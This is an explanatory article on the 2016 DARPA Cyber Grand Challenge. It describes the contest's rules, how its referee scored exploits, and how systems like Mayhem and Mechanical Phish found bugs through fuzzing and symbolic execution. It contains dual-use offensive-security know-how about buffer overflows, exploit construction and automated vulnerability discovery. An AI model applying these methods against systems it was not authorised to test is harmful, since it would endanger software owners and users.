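# The 2016 DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge: machine-judged hacking and the gap to human teams

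## The contest and how it was set up

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a computer-security contest in which only machines could compete. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, announced it in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven automated systems competed for a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest's data. They looked for flaws in programs they had never seen, used those flaws to attack each other, and repaired their own copies of the programs. Software scored every move. DARPA (2016) confirmed the following morning that the winner was Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh start-up ForAllSecure.

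Mayhem went straight on to the hacking tournament at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference opening in the same city. The tournament's organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), had offered the winning machine a place alongside fourteen human teams. Mayhem finished last, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016).

DARPA's contest divided hacking into parts that a program could score by checking whether an attack succeeded, whether a repaired program still worked, and how much slower it ran. Mayhem had the highest total score. It is hard to measure how well this kind of success predicts the ability to carry out a whole attack and defence against capable opponents, from an unfamiliar program to a final result. The 2016 contest offers some unusually direct evidence, because Mayhem played in both the machine contest and a contest against human teams within a few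 days.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a reserved block of memory, called a buffer, than the block can hold. In the first example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a program reserves space for 20 characters and asks for the user's last name, but never checks the length of the answer. If someone types a 24-character name, the extra characters overwrite whatever is in memory just past the buffer.

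The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner did not intend. A long name typed at random will often just crash the program. But the memory near the buffer may hold the address of the instruction the program should run next, and an attacker who overwrites that address with a carefully chosen name can control what runs. An exploit is an input, or a small program that sends inputs, that uses a vulnerability to gain control or read secret data. The repair, or patch, is short in this case. It checks the length of the name and rejects anything over the limit.

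A programmer with the source code, the readable text in which people write software, could make that repair in a line or two. The machines in the contest received only binaries, programs in the compiled form that a processor runs. A binary of the example would normally contain no "last name" label and no plain statement that the buffer holds 20 characters. A system had to work out from the processor instructions that input could run past the end of a buffer, then fit a check into the compiled program without breaking the rest of it.

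Security experts test these skills against each other in contests called capture the flag (CTF), where the flag is typically a piece of secret data on an opponent's computer. LegitBS explain that in the simpler format, the organisers set independent puzzles and teams earn points for solving them. In the attack-and-defence format, each team protects its own copies of some flawed programs and attacks the other teams' identical copies. A team that finds the overflow in the name program must therefore patch its own copy as well as exploit the flaw in its opponents' copies.

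In an attack-and-defence contest, a team could make every attack fail by switching its program off. Organisers discourage this by sending ordinary requests to every copy and penalising any team whose copy stops answering properly. A patch that rejected all names would defeat the exploit but fail this test.

### What DARPA wanted

DARPA argued for automation because software flaws took too long to find and fix. *Top Teams’ Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (DARPA, 2016) cites Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years and exposed an estimated half a million secure servers. Heartbleed was an outlier, but the agency put the average time to discovery and repair at ten months. Mike Walker, the DARPA programme manager who launched the contest, told Pellerin (2016), a reporter for the Defense Department's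 news service, that intruders could exploit an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone noticed, and that vendors then took a median of about 24 days to issue a patch. Walker wanted to cut the whole process to minutes or seconds.

DARPA's stated ambition went beyond speed. Its *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) described machines that would reason better than human experts, but the agency expected much less from the contest itself. The programme's web page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, warned that the first generation of systems would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend working networks, and said the contest would give them a "league of their own". The model was DARPA's 2004 race for driverless vehicles, whose entrants were nowhere near ready for the highway. Three weeks before the final, Walker was still unsure whether this kind of autonomy made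 sense even as a concept. On the morning of the match with humans, Walker told reporters that any finish for Mayhem except last "would be shocking". The organisers thus expected Mayhem to finish last, and they hoped the 2016 contest would provide a proof of concept.

DARPA (2013) announced the contest on 22 October 2013, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Teams could apply for DARPA funding or enter an open track at their own expense. Thirty-five teams had registered by 3 June 2014, when the agency released the contest's operating system (DARPA, 2014), and the total eventually reached 104. Of these, 28 got through two practice rounds to the qualifier on 3 June 2015. A month later, DARPA (2015) named seven finalists and promised each $750,000 to prepare. By July 2016 the agency had spent $55 million on the whole effort.

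### The seven finalists

The finalists ranged from a large defence contractor to a pair of academics.

| System | Team | Who built it | Entry | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Start-up of security researchers from Carnegie Mellon University | Funded | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx | The software-analysis company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Funded | $1 million |
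| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | Computer science graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara | Open | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | Engineers from Raytheon, the defence contractor | Open | None |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | A team with ties to the University of California, Berkeley | Funded | None |
| Jima | CSDS | A professor and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Idaho | Open | None |
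| Crspy | disekt | Four regular CTF players at a technology incubator in Athens, Georgia | Open | None |

DARPA used the term "cyber reasoning system" for a machine that finds, exploits and patches flaws with no human help. The agency supplied the hardware for the final, so a richer team could not gain an advantage by buying better machines. According to Pellerin, each team's computer had about 1,000 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) lists 64 linked computers, or nodes, for Xandra, which Davidson's team built, with 1,280 cores and 16 terabytes of memory in total.

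The rules banned human help with any of the reasoning, including studying the binaries and writing patches, on pain of disqualification. In the qualifier, which teams played over the internet from their own computers, DARPA relied on secret safeguards. It could enforce the ban more strictly at the final in Las Vegas. Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), the teams lost access to their machines at 3 p.m. the day before the final. Staff then disconnected the cable and certified an air gap, a physical separation from every outside network, which only the referees and the programme manager could cross. Contest data left through a one-way link. The machines received no special signal that the final had begun. If one broke down, the referees could try to reinstall it from a sealed disc, but without help from its builders.

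### DECREE

The contest programs ran on the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment (DECREE), a stripped-down system that DARPA built by extending Linux. One motive was safety. Because DECREE was incompatible with all other software, researchers could attack programs written for it without endangering anyone else's.

The larger effect was on difficulty. A program that wants something from the operating system, such as a file or a network connection, asks for it through a system call. Linux offers hundreds of these. DECREE had seven, which Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, list in full:

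- end the program
- send data
- receive data
- wait until data can move
- obtain memory
- give memory back
- get random data

The contest programs had no files to use, and nothing survived from one run to the next. Except for a library that DARPA supplied, the programmers who wrote them also had to compile all their code with a single compiler and could not write processor instructions by hand.

A tool that analyses a program needs a model of every way the program can interact with its environment. If the program reads a settings file, the tool has to account for anything the file might contain. If the program reads the clock, the tool has to account for any time of day. On DECREE, the contest's operating system, nearly everything that could influence a program arrived through the system call for receiving data, which an attacker would also use to deliver malicious input.

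The system also made runs repeatable. LegitBS explain that a DECREE program given the same starting conditions and input should execute the same instructions and produce the same output every time. A machine that found a crash could therefore reproduce and study it, and a referee could send the same requests to an original program and its patched version and compare the responses. However, some contest programs used the system's call for random data to issue a new value on each run and required it to be sent back, so a fixed recording of an earlier attack would fail against them.

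Many members of Shellphish, whose system placed third, considered DECREE "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible" with the technology of the time. Their judgement deserves weight because they had every reason to credit their own methods first. DECREE also limits what the results can support. A machine that did well on it had shown that it could reason about compiled code, but had not had to cope with the files, clocks and stored data of ordinary software. Some competitors were optimistic about how much of this ability carried over. The security company Trail of Bits, whose system played in the qualifier, reported that all its core components came from tools that already worked on real Linux programs. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and which *SoK* (2026) analyses, moved to real open-source software.

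### The 2015 qualifier

On 3 June 2015 the 28 teams received 131 unseen programs, each with at least one deliberate vulnerability, and had 24 hours to return patched versions along with inputs that proved the flaws. DARPA contrasted this with human tournaments, where experts typically work on about ten programs over 48 hours. This is a fair comparison of volume, but it does not account for how hard the programs were.

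Nobody attacked anybody in the qualifier. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who helped to design the scoring, describe it in Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, as an approximation of a single round of the final. Each program earned a score of its own:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Security was between 1 and 2 if the patched version stopped at least one of the attacks supplied by the program's author, and 0 otherwise. Evaluation was 2 if the system also submitted an input that crashed the original program, and 1 if it did not. (In the final, a crash was no longer enough, and systems had to show that they could control the program or leak a secret from it.) Availability ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how well the patched program still worked and how much slower or larger it had become. The three scores were multiplied, so a complete solution was worth 4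 points. A system that returned every program unchanged scored nothing, as did one that found flaws without fixing any.

Fifteen of the 28 systems suffered catastrophic failures as soon as the contest started, according to The Verge's *DARPA’s quest for automated bug-hunters is heating up*. Between them, though, the competitors fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew of. DARPA emphasised this figure, but Walker told Pellerin that no individual system had come close to it and that reaching it required combining the best solution from each competitor. Choosing those solutions requires seeing the scores first, which no machine could do during the contest.

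Walker also said that the machines had proved at least one serious flaw in 73 percent of the programs, or about 96 of the 131. LegitBS gives a slightly higher count of more than 99. Both figures are probably totals for all the machines combined, because 65 programs were enough for second place among the individual systems.

The system that found flaws in 65 programs belonged to Trail of Bits, and it did not reach the final. The company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) is a candid account of why. The system also patched 94 programs and had the fourth-best security score, but it placed ninth overall, two places short of qualifying.

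The patches were the problem. To repair a binary, the system translated it into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate language that compilers use, added checks on memory access, and converted the result back into a binary. Of the 94 programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some, and 8 no longer worked. Most of the patched programs ran slowly, and Trail of Bits ranked last among the top ten teams on speed and memory use.

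The company's engineers had not expected this, because DARPA kept its measuring tools secret to stop teams from gaming them. In the engineers' own tests, even the worst of their patching methods added a median of 33 percent to processor time and 69 percent to memory use. Memory looked like the problem, so they reduced memory use in ways that increased processor time. The official measurements were 76 percent for processor time and 28 percent for memory.

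The scoring formula penalised this heavily. As Price and colleagues explain, only the worst of a program's overheads counted towards its performance score. The first 10 percent was free, and an overhead of 100 percent reduced availability to zero. With a linear penalty between those points, a program with an overhead of 76 percent would have kept about 27 percent of the score, and the organisers' curve fell faster than that. Availability multiplied everything else, so the points for finding flaws and stopping attacks shrank in the same proportion. Trail of Bits had measured its own score as 106, enough for second place, but its official score was 21.36.

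Trail of Bits nevertheless concluded that the result proved "without a doubt" that one could automate the actions of a talented software auditor. The counts of 65 and 94 support this for finding flaws and closing them, but are weaker evidence for delivering a repair that an owner would want to run. The engineers believed they would have fixed the slowness had they known about it. They could have found out at the two scored practice events that DARPA held with the official measuring system, in December 2014 and April 2015, but their patching software was not fully working until after the second.

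Shellphish had entered with far less. It qualified with a prototype that its members built in a few weeks and that, by their own account, crashed more often than the programs it was meant to crash.

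## How a program judged whether an attack worked

In the qualifier, an input that crashed a program counted as a successful attack. Many crashes are harmless, so DARPA set a stricter standard for the final. Software still had to be able to apply that standard because the organisers had ruled out human judges.

### Why there were no human judges

Price and colleagues explain that a program judged the attacks partly because the machines would submit far more than people could mark by hand. They also wanted to treat every method alike, so the score could depend only on what a machine submitted, not on how the machine had produced it.

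Human judges would also have had to make decisions that a losing team could dispute, such as how many flaws a machine had found. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) explains that a machine that has found one buffer overflow can generate thousands of inputs that overflow the same buffer with different contents. Those inputs are hard to tell apart from the inputs of a machine that has found many separate flaws, which is a much greater achievement. DARPA concluded that its staff could separate the two only by subjective judgement, so in the qualifier it accepted one attack per program and gave no credit for a second flaw.

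DARPA declined to define a software flaw. Competitors could prove any flaw they found by sending an input over the network and causing an effect that the organisers' instruments could detect. The organisers therefore had to choose an effect that software could easily recognise and that was very unlikely to occur unless the attacker had really found a flaw.

The rules allowed expert judgement only as a last resort for breaking ties. If teams tied for a prize in the final, the organisers would remove the last round from their scores, then the round before it, and so on until the tie broke. If the scores stayed level all the way back, DARPA would rank the teams by expert opinion.

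### The crash test

The qualifier accepted the kinds of crash that memory corruption tends to cause, such as when a program tries to use memory it cannot access or run an invalid instruction. A long string of random letters typed into the last-name program might well pass this test without giving an attacker any control. When a competitor asked how DARPA would prove that every accepted crash could let an attacker run code, DARPA replied that it did not claim this and did not intend to prove it.

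The test could also miss a real flaw. In DARPA's *Event FAQ*, a competitor reports that a long string crashed one of the sample programs when sent by hand but did nothing when submitted as a formal attack. The formal attack failed because it sent its data and disconnected immediately, while the program was built to send the first message. If the attack disconnected too soon, the program failed to deliver its message and exited cleanly before reading the malicious input.

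For the qualifier, DARPA reduced this problem by building a more reliable system for running attacks. In the final, it left reliability to the competitors.

### Type 1: controlling the program

In the final, each attack was a small DECREE program, which DARPA called a proof of vulnerability (PoV). A PoV could prove a flaw in one of two ways.

A Type 1 attack had to show control over what the target would do next. A processor keeps the values it is working on in a few storage slots called registers, which held 32 bits each in the contest. One of them, the instruction pointer, holds the address of the next instruction. The attack had to control this register and one other. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* (CFE was the agency's abbreviation for the final) gives the steps, in which the attack communicates with the referee, the organisers' scoring software, over a private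 channel:

1. The attack tells the referee which bits of the instruction pointer it can control. It must choose at least 20 of the 32.
2. It picks one of eight general-purpose registers and at least 20 bits of that register.
3. The referee sends back the values that those bits must take.
4. The attack works the values into its input and sends the input to the target.
5. The target must crash at the required address, with the required value in the second register.

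The attack could choose which bits of an address to control because many flaws give only partial control. For example, if a program accepts only plain English text, the top bit of every byte is zero, so the attacker can set at most 28 bits of an address. The referee supplied the values only after the attack had started, so an input that always crashed the target at the same address would fail.

Lunge Technology's *Final Event Style Sample Challenge* describes the organisers' template for contest programs, which contains about the simplest flaw that could pass. If the input begins with the letters ABC, the program reads a function's address and an argument from the network and calls the function with that argument. An attack only needs to send those letters and the referee's two values.

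Price and colleagues describe Type 1 as a stand-in for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs instructions of their choosing on someone else's computer. In a real attack, the address would lead to those instructions, but in the contest the program crashed on reaching it, and the referee checked the registers at that moment.

### Type 2: reading a secret

Type 2 stood for the theft of secret data. Heartbleed, which DARPA cited when it argued for automation, was this kind of flaw because it let outsiders read parts of a server's memory.

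According to DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, a guide for the people who wrote the contest programs, each program's memory contained a page of 4,096 pseudo-random bytes. The page was always at the same address, but its contents were new for every connection. After the attack declared itself Type 2, the referee sent it the page's address and size and the number of bytes to retrieve. The attack then had to make the target reveal four consecutive bytes from anywhere in the page and send those bytes to the referee, which compared them with the page's actual contents.

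A defender might have tried to stop these attacks by blocking all access to the page, so DARPA encouraged challenge authors to make each program use the page in its normal work, for example as a list of passwords or the map of a maze. A patched program that could no longer read the page would then fail its functionality tests.

The two types describe what an attack proved, but an attack could be capable of more than it proved. Lunge Technology's *CROMU 00064 5 2 5 1*, a forensic log from the final, records a Type 2 attack by Mayhem on the University of Idaho's copy of a program in round 5. Mayhem's input overwrote the address a function would return to when it finished. The program then jumped to instructions in the input, which read from a point 2,612 bytes into the secret page. Mayhem had run its own code on the target to pass a test that required only a leak.

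### Passing by luck

An attack with no control over its target could still pass by chance. For Type 1, it would have to match 20 bits in each of two registers. The chance of matching one register is 1 in 2^20, or about 1 in a million, so the chance of matching both is 1 in 2^40, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

Type 2 was far easier to guess. Four bytes contain 32 bits, so they can take 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. But the referee accepted four consecutive bytes from anywhere in the page, and a page of 4,096 bytes has 4,093 places where such a sequence can start:

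4,093 ÷ 2^32 ≈ 1 in 1.05 million

When one team's system had no working attack for a program, it submitted a PoV that guessed four bytes. Price and colleagues report that one of these guesses was correct.

How surprising this was depends on how many guesses the team could make. A machine could launch, or "throw", an attack up to 10 times per round against each rival's copy of a program. It had six rivals, and DARPA allowed no attacks during a program's first round. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* lists 82 programs, each active for at least 15 of the 96 rounds, so a team's allowance over the whole game was at least roughly

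82 programs × 14 rounds × 6 rivals × 10 throws = 68,880

DARPA also capped the number of active programs at 30 per round, which puts the most a team could have thrown at

30 programs × 95 rounds × 6 rivals × 10 throws = 171,000

The page changed with every connection, so each guess had the same odds regardless of earlier ones. A team that spent its whole allowance on guessing would have had about a 6 percent chance of at least one hit with the smaller number and 15 percent with the larger. The actual chance was lower, because the team guessed only when it had no better attack. The lucky hit was therefore unusual but not very surprising. It was also worth little, since it succeeded against only one rival's copy in a single round. At least two other times, the same system did worse by replacing working attacks with guesses that failed.

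A small change would have made lucky guesses much rarer. If the referee had specified the exact position of the four bytes, each guess would have had a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, and 171,000 guesses would have had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of producing a hit. For Type 1, the same number of blind attempts would have had about a 1 in 6 million chance. The machines therefore proved flaws in the 20 programs almost entirely through real attacks.

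### How the referee ran the attacks

In older attack-and-defence contests, teams might plug into the same network switch and attack each other directly. Thompson and Vidas (2018), who worked on the contest for three years, explain in their talk *CGC Monitor* that DARPA put its own machines between the teams. A competitor uploaded its PoV and named the target. In the next round, a dedicated computer launched the attack against the computer running the defender's programs, with the traffic passing through the defender's network filter. Each attempt could last up to 15 seconds.

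The referee mixed the attacks in with up to 1,050 functionality tests per program in each round. Defenders received a copy of the traffic but had to identify the hostile connections themselves. The attacker's machine received feedback on whether its proof of vulnerability (PoV) had succeeded.

The organisers also wanted to be able to replay any round and get the same scores, but the secret pages had to be unpredictable. The organisers used pseudo-random number generators, whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting number, the seed. Anyone with the seed could repeat the game exactly, but someone who learned it beforehand could also have predicted the secret bytes.

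DARPA dealt with this by building the seed from eight phrases, one from each team and one of its own. On 10 June 2016, a week before the teams' deadline, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of its phrase. The fingerprint did not reveal the phrase but would expose any later change, so DARPA could not wait for the teams' entries and then pick a phrase that produced a convenient seed. The teams' phrases became public the day before the final, but DARPA's stayed secret until afterwards, so the teams could not calculate the seed in advance.

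Competitors could also cheat by attacking the referee, which had to run programs written by some of the best hackers in the world. Thompson and Vidas put the prize pool at up to $6.75 million and note that the rules banned any attempt to subvert the contest's infrastructure. To enforce the ban, their team built the CGC Monitor, a simulated copy of the whole game that ran on 32 dedicated servers. The team ran the competitors' PoVs, patched programs and network filters in this copy and watched the operating system for signs of a takeover, such as attempts to gain a more privileged user account, changes to the tables that control access to memory, and any code that should not have been running. The Monitor found no subversion attempts of the kinds it could detect.

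Analysts could also use the simulation to study legitimate attacks, pausing it at the moment an attack succeeded and running the program backwards to find the flaw responsible. The authors had planted 109 flaws in the 82 programs, and the machines had produced working attacks on 20 of the programs. Ten of the 20 did not work as the author had intended, with four using the planted flaw in an unexpected way and six using flaws that the author had not known about. (*DARPA CGC Recap*, an earlier message to a security mailing list, had put the number of programs with unintended flaws at five or more.) Judges working from a list of planted flaws would have rejected the attacks on unknown flaws, but DARPA's test accepted them because it checked only an attack's effect.

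### What a successful attack certified

Because the test did not check what caused a result, a pass is also limited evidence of skill. Thompson observed that the contest had shown "quite well" that a machine can exploit a flaw without understanding what or where it is. A successful PoV established that a particular copy of a program had a flaw, and that the machine could use it to control the next instruction or read protected memory. This is difficult, and much stronger evidence than a crash. But a Type 1 PoV did not require the machine to run any code of its own, which can be a separate obstacle on a well-defended system. DARPA warned competitors that defences designed to stop attackers from running their own code would not necessarily stop an attack from scoring.

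Much of a real intrusion happens before or after this step. An intruder has to choose a target and find out what software it runs. In the contest, DARPA gave each machine the program, guaranteed that it contained a flaw, and supplied the address of the secret. A real intruder also usually wants to keep access once inside, which was impossible in the contest because DECREE kept nothing from one run to the next. There was also no network to move through, because each competitor defended a single computer and the programs on it could not open connections.

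Stealth mattered a little, because a rival could find an attack in the recorded traffic and use it against its creator. Price and colleagues point out that a stream of useless attacks could hide a real one. The scoring did not penalize failed attacks, so a machine could keep trying without the risk that an alarm would end the operation.

### Proving that no flaw remains

Apart from the rare lucky guess, a PoV passes only if the program has a flaw. Failure is very weak evidence that the program is safe, because the attacker may have overlooked the flaw, or found it but failed because of timing, as the competitor with the sample program did.

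A test would have to account for every input a program could receive to establish that no flaw remains. Running every input is impractical even for the last-name program, which would have about 6 × 10^57 possible inputs if it accepted exactly 24 characters with 256 possible values each. DARPA required the contest programs to be complex enough that nobody could simply test every input. It also required each author to supply a corrected version that resisted the author's own attacks, but this could not rule out flaws the author had never noticed, and the machines found six of those.

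Price and colleagues therefore judged a program's security only by its record against attacks that someone actually launched. In the qualifier, these included attacks written by the program's author. The organisers dropped these prepared attacks from the final because they expected the machines to keep replacing their programs, and thought the attacks were unlikely to work after the first round.

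This left the seven machines as the only source of evidence against each other. They successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 programs, so the referee counted every copy of the other 62 as secure, patched or not, although their authors had planted at least one working flaw in each.

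## How the machines found flaws and built exploits

For every successful attack in the final, a machine first had to find an input that made a program misbehave, usually by crashing it. It then had to turn that input into a proof of vulnerability (PoV) that met the referee's requirements. Shellphish published the code of its system, Mechanical Phish, and a long description of how it worked, so its process for getting from an unseen binary to an accepted PoV is the easiest to follow.

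A slightly harder version of the last-name program reads a four-byte number before asking for a name, and exits unless the number is 19,114,957. If the number is right, the program copies the user's last name into a 20-byte buffer without checking its length. The overflow is the same as before, but an input must now include the right number to reach it.

Some tools look for flaws by examining a program without running it. In principle this can cover every path through the code. However, these tools have to approximate where some jumps lead, so they can raise false alarms or miss flaws (Brooks, 2017, *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*). Team Shellphish objected that they can warn that a flaw may exist but do not produce an input that triggers it, so the team relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution, which do.

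### Fuzzing with AFL

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it misbehave. Shellphish used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), an open-source fuzzer by Michal Zalewski of Google, and reports that every other competitor did too. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a post by one of the builders of the runner-up, Xandra, says only that at least three other teams used it, but its author relied on what rivals had published. By either account, at least four of the seven machines used AFL.

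AFL alters its inputs more or less blindly, but it is selective about which ones it keeps. It records which parts of the program each input reaches and builds on those that reach somewhere new. In simplified form, American Fuzzy Lop's *The afl-fuzz approach* gives the procedure as a loop:

1. Take the next input from a queue, which starts with a few samples.
2. Trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.
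3. Make many altered copies and run the program on each.
4. If a copy causes a transition that no earlier input caused, add it to the queue.

A transition is a move from one basic block to another, and a basic block is a stretch of instructions with no branches. AFL also counts how many times an input makes the program repeat a loop. It groups the counts into ranges that double in size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so a loop that can run 1,000 times adds about ten inputs to the queue instead of 1,000.

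This feedback can save a lot of work. Suppose the example program checked its number one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so AFL would need about 256 tries on average to get the first one right. The program would then move on to the next comparison, and AFL would register a new transition and keep the input. Finding all four bytes this way would take about 1,000 tries, provided AFL altered the right byte each time.

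But the example program compares all four bytes at once. A number with three correct bytes sends it down the same path as a number with none, so AFL has nothing to build on. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, use this very check to show where fuzzing fails. AFL can only guess, and each guess has one chance in

2^32 = 4,294,967,296

At an assumed speed of 1,000 runs a second, one processor core would need about 50 days on average. The qualifier lasted 24 hours.

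Zalewski described AFL as a "collection of hacks" that had proved surprisingly effective in practice, not as the product of a theory. AFL++, a successor project, still publishes his statement in its *Technical Details*. The finalists added hacks of their own. Shellphish removed all randomness from the programs while fuzzing them, by filling the secret page with constant data and making the system call for random data return the same values every time. Otherwise, an input that reached new code on one run might have failed to reach it on the next. The team also saved time by starting each run just before the program first read input, because everything up to that point was now identical across runs.

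A fuzzer works better when it starts from good inputs, and the contest supplied plenty in the recorded traffic that each machine received. This traffic included functionality tests, which were valid exchanges with the programs, and rivals' attacks, which might lead AFL directly to flawed code.

Xandra's builders describe two problems with using these recordings. First, the traffic could amount to thousands of files per program, most of them repetitive, so they used a modified copy of AFL to keep only the inputs that reached new code. Second, some programs required users to send back random values. One of DARPA's sample programs issued a new ID for each login, so thousands of recordings all ended in the same error when Xandra replayed them.

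Xandra searched for strings that appeared in both the recorded input and the recorded output but not in the new output. These were probably IDs that the user had to repeat. The system replaced them with strings from the new output and tried again. It could not always identify the right replacement, but AFL was fast enough to test thousands of them and keep any that reached new code.

### Symbolic execution

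Symbolic execution can find the number in the example almost at once. A symbolic execution tool treats the input as unknown and follows the program's instructions, recording their effects on it as equations. If x stands for the four input bytes, the path splits at the comparison into one branch where x equals 19,114,957 and another where it does not. To find an input that takes the first branch, the tool passes that branch's equation to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, and the solver returns 19,114,957.

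*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly every competitor used symbolic execution. None could rely on it alone, partly because it is slow. A fuzzer runs the program directly on the processor at close to full speed, while a symbolic execution tool has to interpret each instruction in software and also spend time solving the equations.

The bigger problem is the number of paths. Each branch that depends on the input can split one path into two. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 100 characters and continues only if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. A person would type 25 Bs and 75 other letters. A symbolic execution tool has to consider two cases for the first character, four for the first two, and so on:

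2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 paths

Researchers call this path explosion. AFL handles the same program better because it tracks how many times the comparison succeeded rather than every possible arrangement of Bs. It can then progress from inputs with a few Bs to inputs with more.

According to the notes distributed with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), symbolic execution and similar techniques were extremely promising in experiments but tended to have speed and reliability problems in practice. The finalists' experience supports both points.

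### How Driller alternated the two methods

Driller was the part of Mechanical Phish that looked for crashes. It ran AFL until AFL got stuck, then used symbolic execution to get past the obstacle.

The idea depends on the difference between general and specific input. Almost any value works for general input, such as a last name, but specific input must match one value, such as 19,114,957. Stephens and colleagues picture a program as a series of compartments separated by checks on specific input. AFL explores a compartment well but rarely gets past a check. A solver can get past the check, but the compartment has too many paths for it to explore.

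Driller considered AFL stuck when it found no new transition after a certain number of alterations, which depended on the length of the input. Driller then passed AFL's most useful inputs to angr, a symbolic execution tool from the team's university lab. To avoid path explosion, it fixed every byte of an input at the value AFL had used, so that only one direction was possible at each branch. As angr followed this path, it checked whether the other direction at each branch would lead to a transition that AFL had never caused. If so, it let the bytes vary again and used the solver to find an input that would go that way. AFL then started altering that input.

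Stephens and colleagues show the benefit of combining fuzzing with symbolic execution, using a program that requires 25 Bs among 100 characters and then a particular four-byte number. AFL can find the Bs but not the number, while symbolic execution on its own has too many arrangements of Bs to explore. Driller lets AFL find one arrangement that works, then uses symbolic execution to follow that path to the second check and solve for the number.

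In the last-name program, AFL would try wrong numbers until it got stuck, and the solver would then supply 19,114,957. AFL would keep inputs that started with this number because they reached new code, and would then vary the name. It would soon try a name long enough to crash the program.

For NRFIN_00017, one of the real programs from the qualifier, the solver had to run three times. The program accepts a design for an electrical system and builds a model of the connections. It starts by reading a number that selects a mode, and the two main modes require 13,980 and 809,110. AFL reached 58 basic blocks and got stuck. The solver supplied both numbers, but AFL soon got stuck at another check. After the solver's second run, AFL found 271 more blocks by itself. The third run opened up another 74, which contained the code for adding certain circuit components, such as 15-amp and 20-amp breakers.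 From there, AFL triggered a flaw caused by a missing check on the input. The search took about two and a quarter hours.

### How much the combination added

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the qualifier's 131 programs, excluding the five made up of several binaries. They allowed up to 24 hours per program, as in the qualifier, and counted how many programs each method could crash.

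| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

AFL found most of the crashes on its own. Of the 58 programs it failed to crash, it got stuck on 41, and in the other 17 it kept finding new paths but no crash before time ran out. Driller's solver found new inputs for only 13 of the 41, and these led to crashes in nine more programs, raising the number of programs crashed by 13 percent over AFL alone. Symbolic execution by itself had already crashed three of those nine, so only six required alternating between fuzzing and symbolic execution.

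The benefit was much larger in the 13 programs where the solver got through. In these, AFL's first attempt covered 28 percent of the transitions found in the experiment. The solver's inputs directly added 15 percent, and AFL found the remaining 57 percent by working from those inputs, so solving a few checks led to most of the transitions found. In the other 28 programs where AFL got stuck, the solver contributed nothing.

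The comparison slightly favoured Driller, which had a shared pool of 64 extra computing nodes for symbolic execution, or about half a node per program. The extra nodes probably mattered little, because AFL would rarely guess its way past a four-byte check even with another half a node per program.

Driller might do less well on unseen programs. Its 77 crashes matched the total of the qualifier's top-scoring team, but the prototype that Shellphish entered in the qualifier had crashed only 42 programs. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that they had more time than the competitors and could refine their methods as they worked. The rise from 42 to 77 therefore reflects both better techniques and practice on the test programs.

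Zalewski raised a related point after Eißfeldt (2016) told AFL's mailing list about the paper in *'Driller' tool uses AFL*. He thought the approach was viable and DARPA's programs were probably a legitimate benchmark, but he considered finding new bugs in real software that other people had already fuzzed heavily to be stronger evidence for any tool.

### Mayhem's version

Mayhem combined the same ingredients, but its builders started from symbolic execution. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes the original engine and focuses mainly on how to explore many paths without running out of time or memory.

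Some earlier tools followed one path at a time and reran the program from the beginning for each new path, which could mean repeating millions of instructions. Others copied the program's entire state at each branch and pursued both directions at once. This avoided the repetition, but the copies soon filled the computer's memory. Mayhem made copies until memory ran short, then saved some of the unfinished paths as checkpoints and came back to them later. Cha and colleagues measured Mayhem running two to ten times as fast as the one-path method.

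The engine also looked for flaws and exploits at the same time. For each path through the program, it kept a formula describing the inputs that would make the program follow that path. When the program was about to jump to an address that depended on the input, Mayhem added conditions requiring that the attacker control the jump and be able to run their own code. Any input that satisfied both the formula and these conditions was a working exploit. Cha and colleagues used this method to exploit flaws in 29 Linux and Windows programs, including two flaws that nobody had documented before.

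David Brumley, one of the engine's creators and the head of ForAllSecure, had considered symbolic execution very promising for academic research, but the contest changed his mind about relying on one technique. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a portfolio in which fuzzing and symbolic execution exchanged results. The portfolio also included crash exploration, which searched the area around a known crash on the theory that a program with one bug probably has others nearby.

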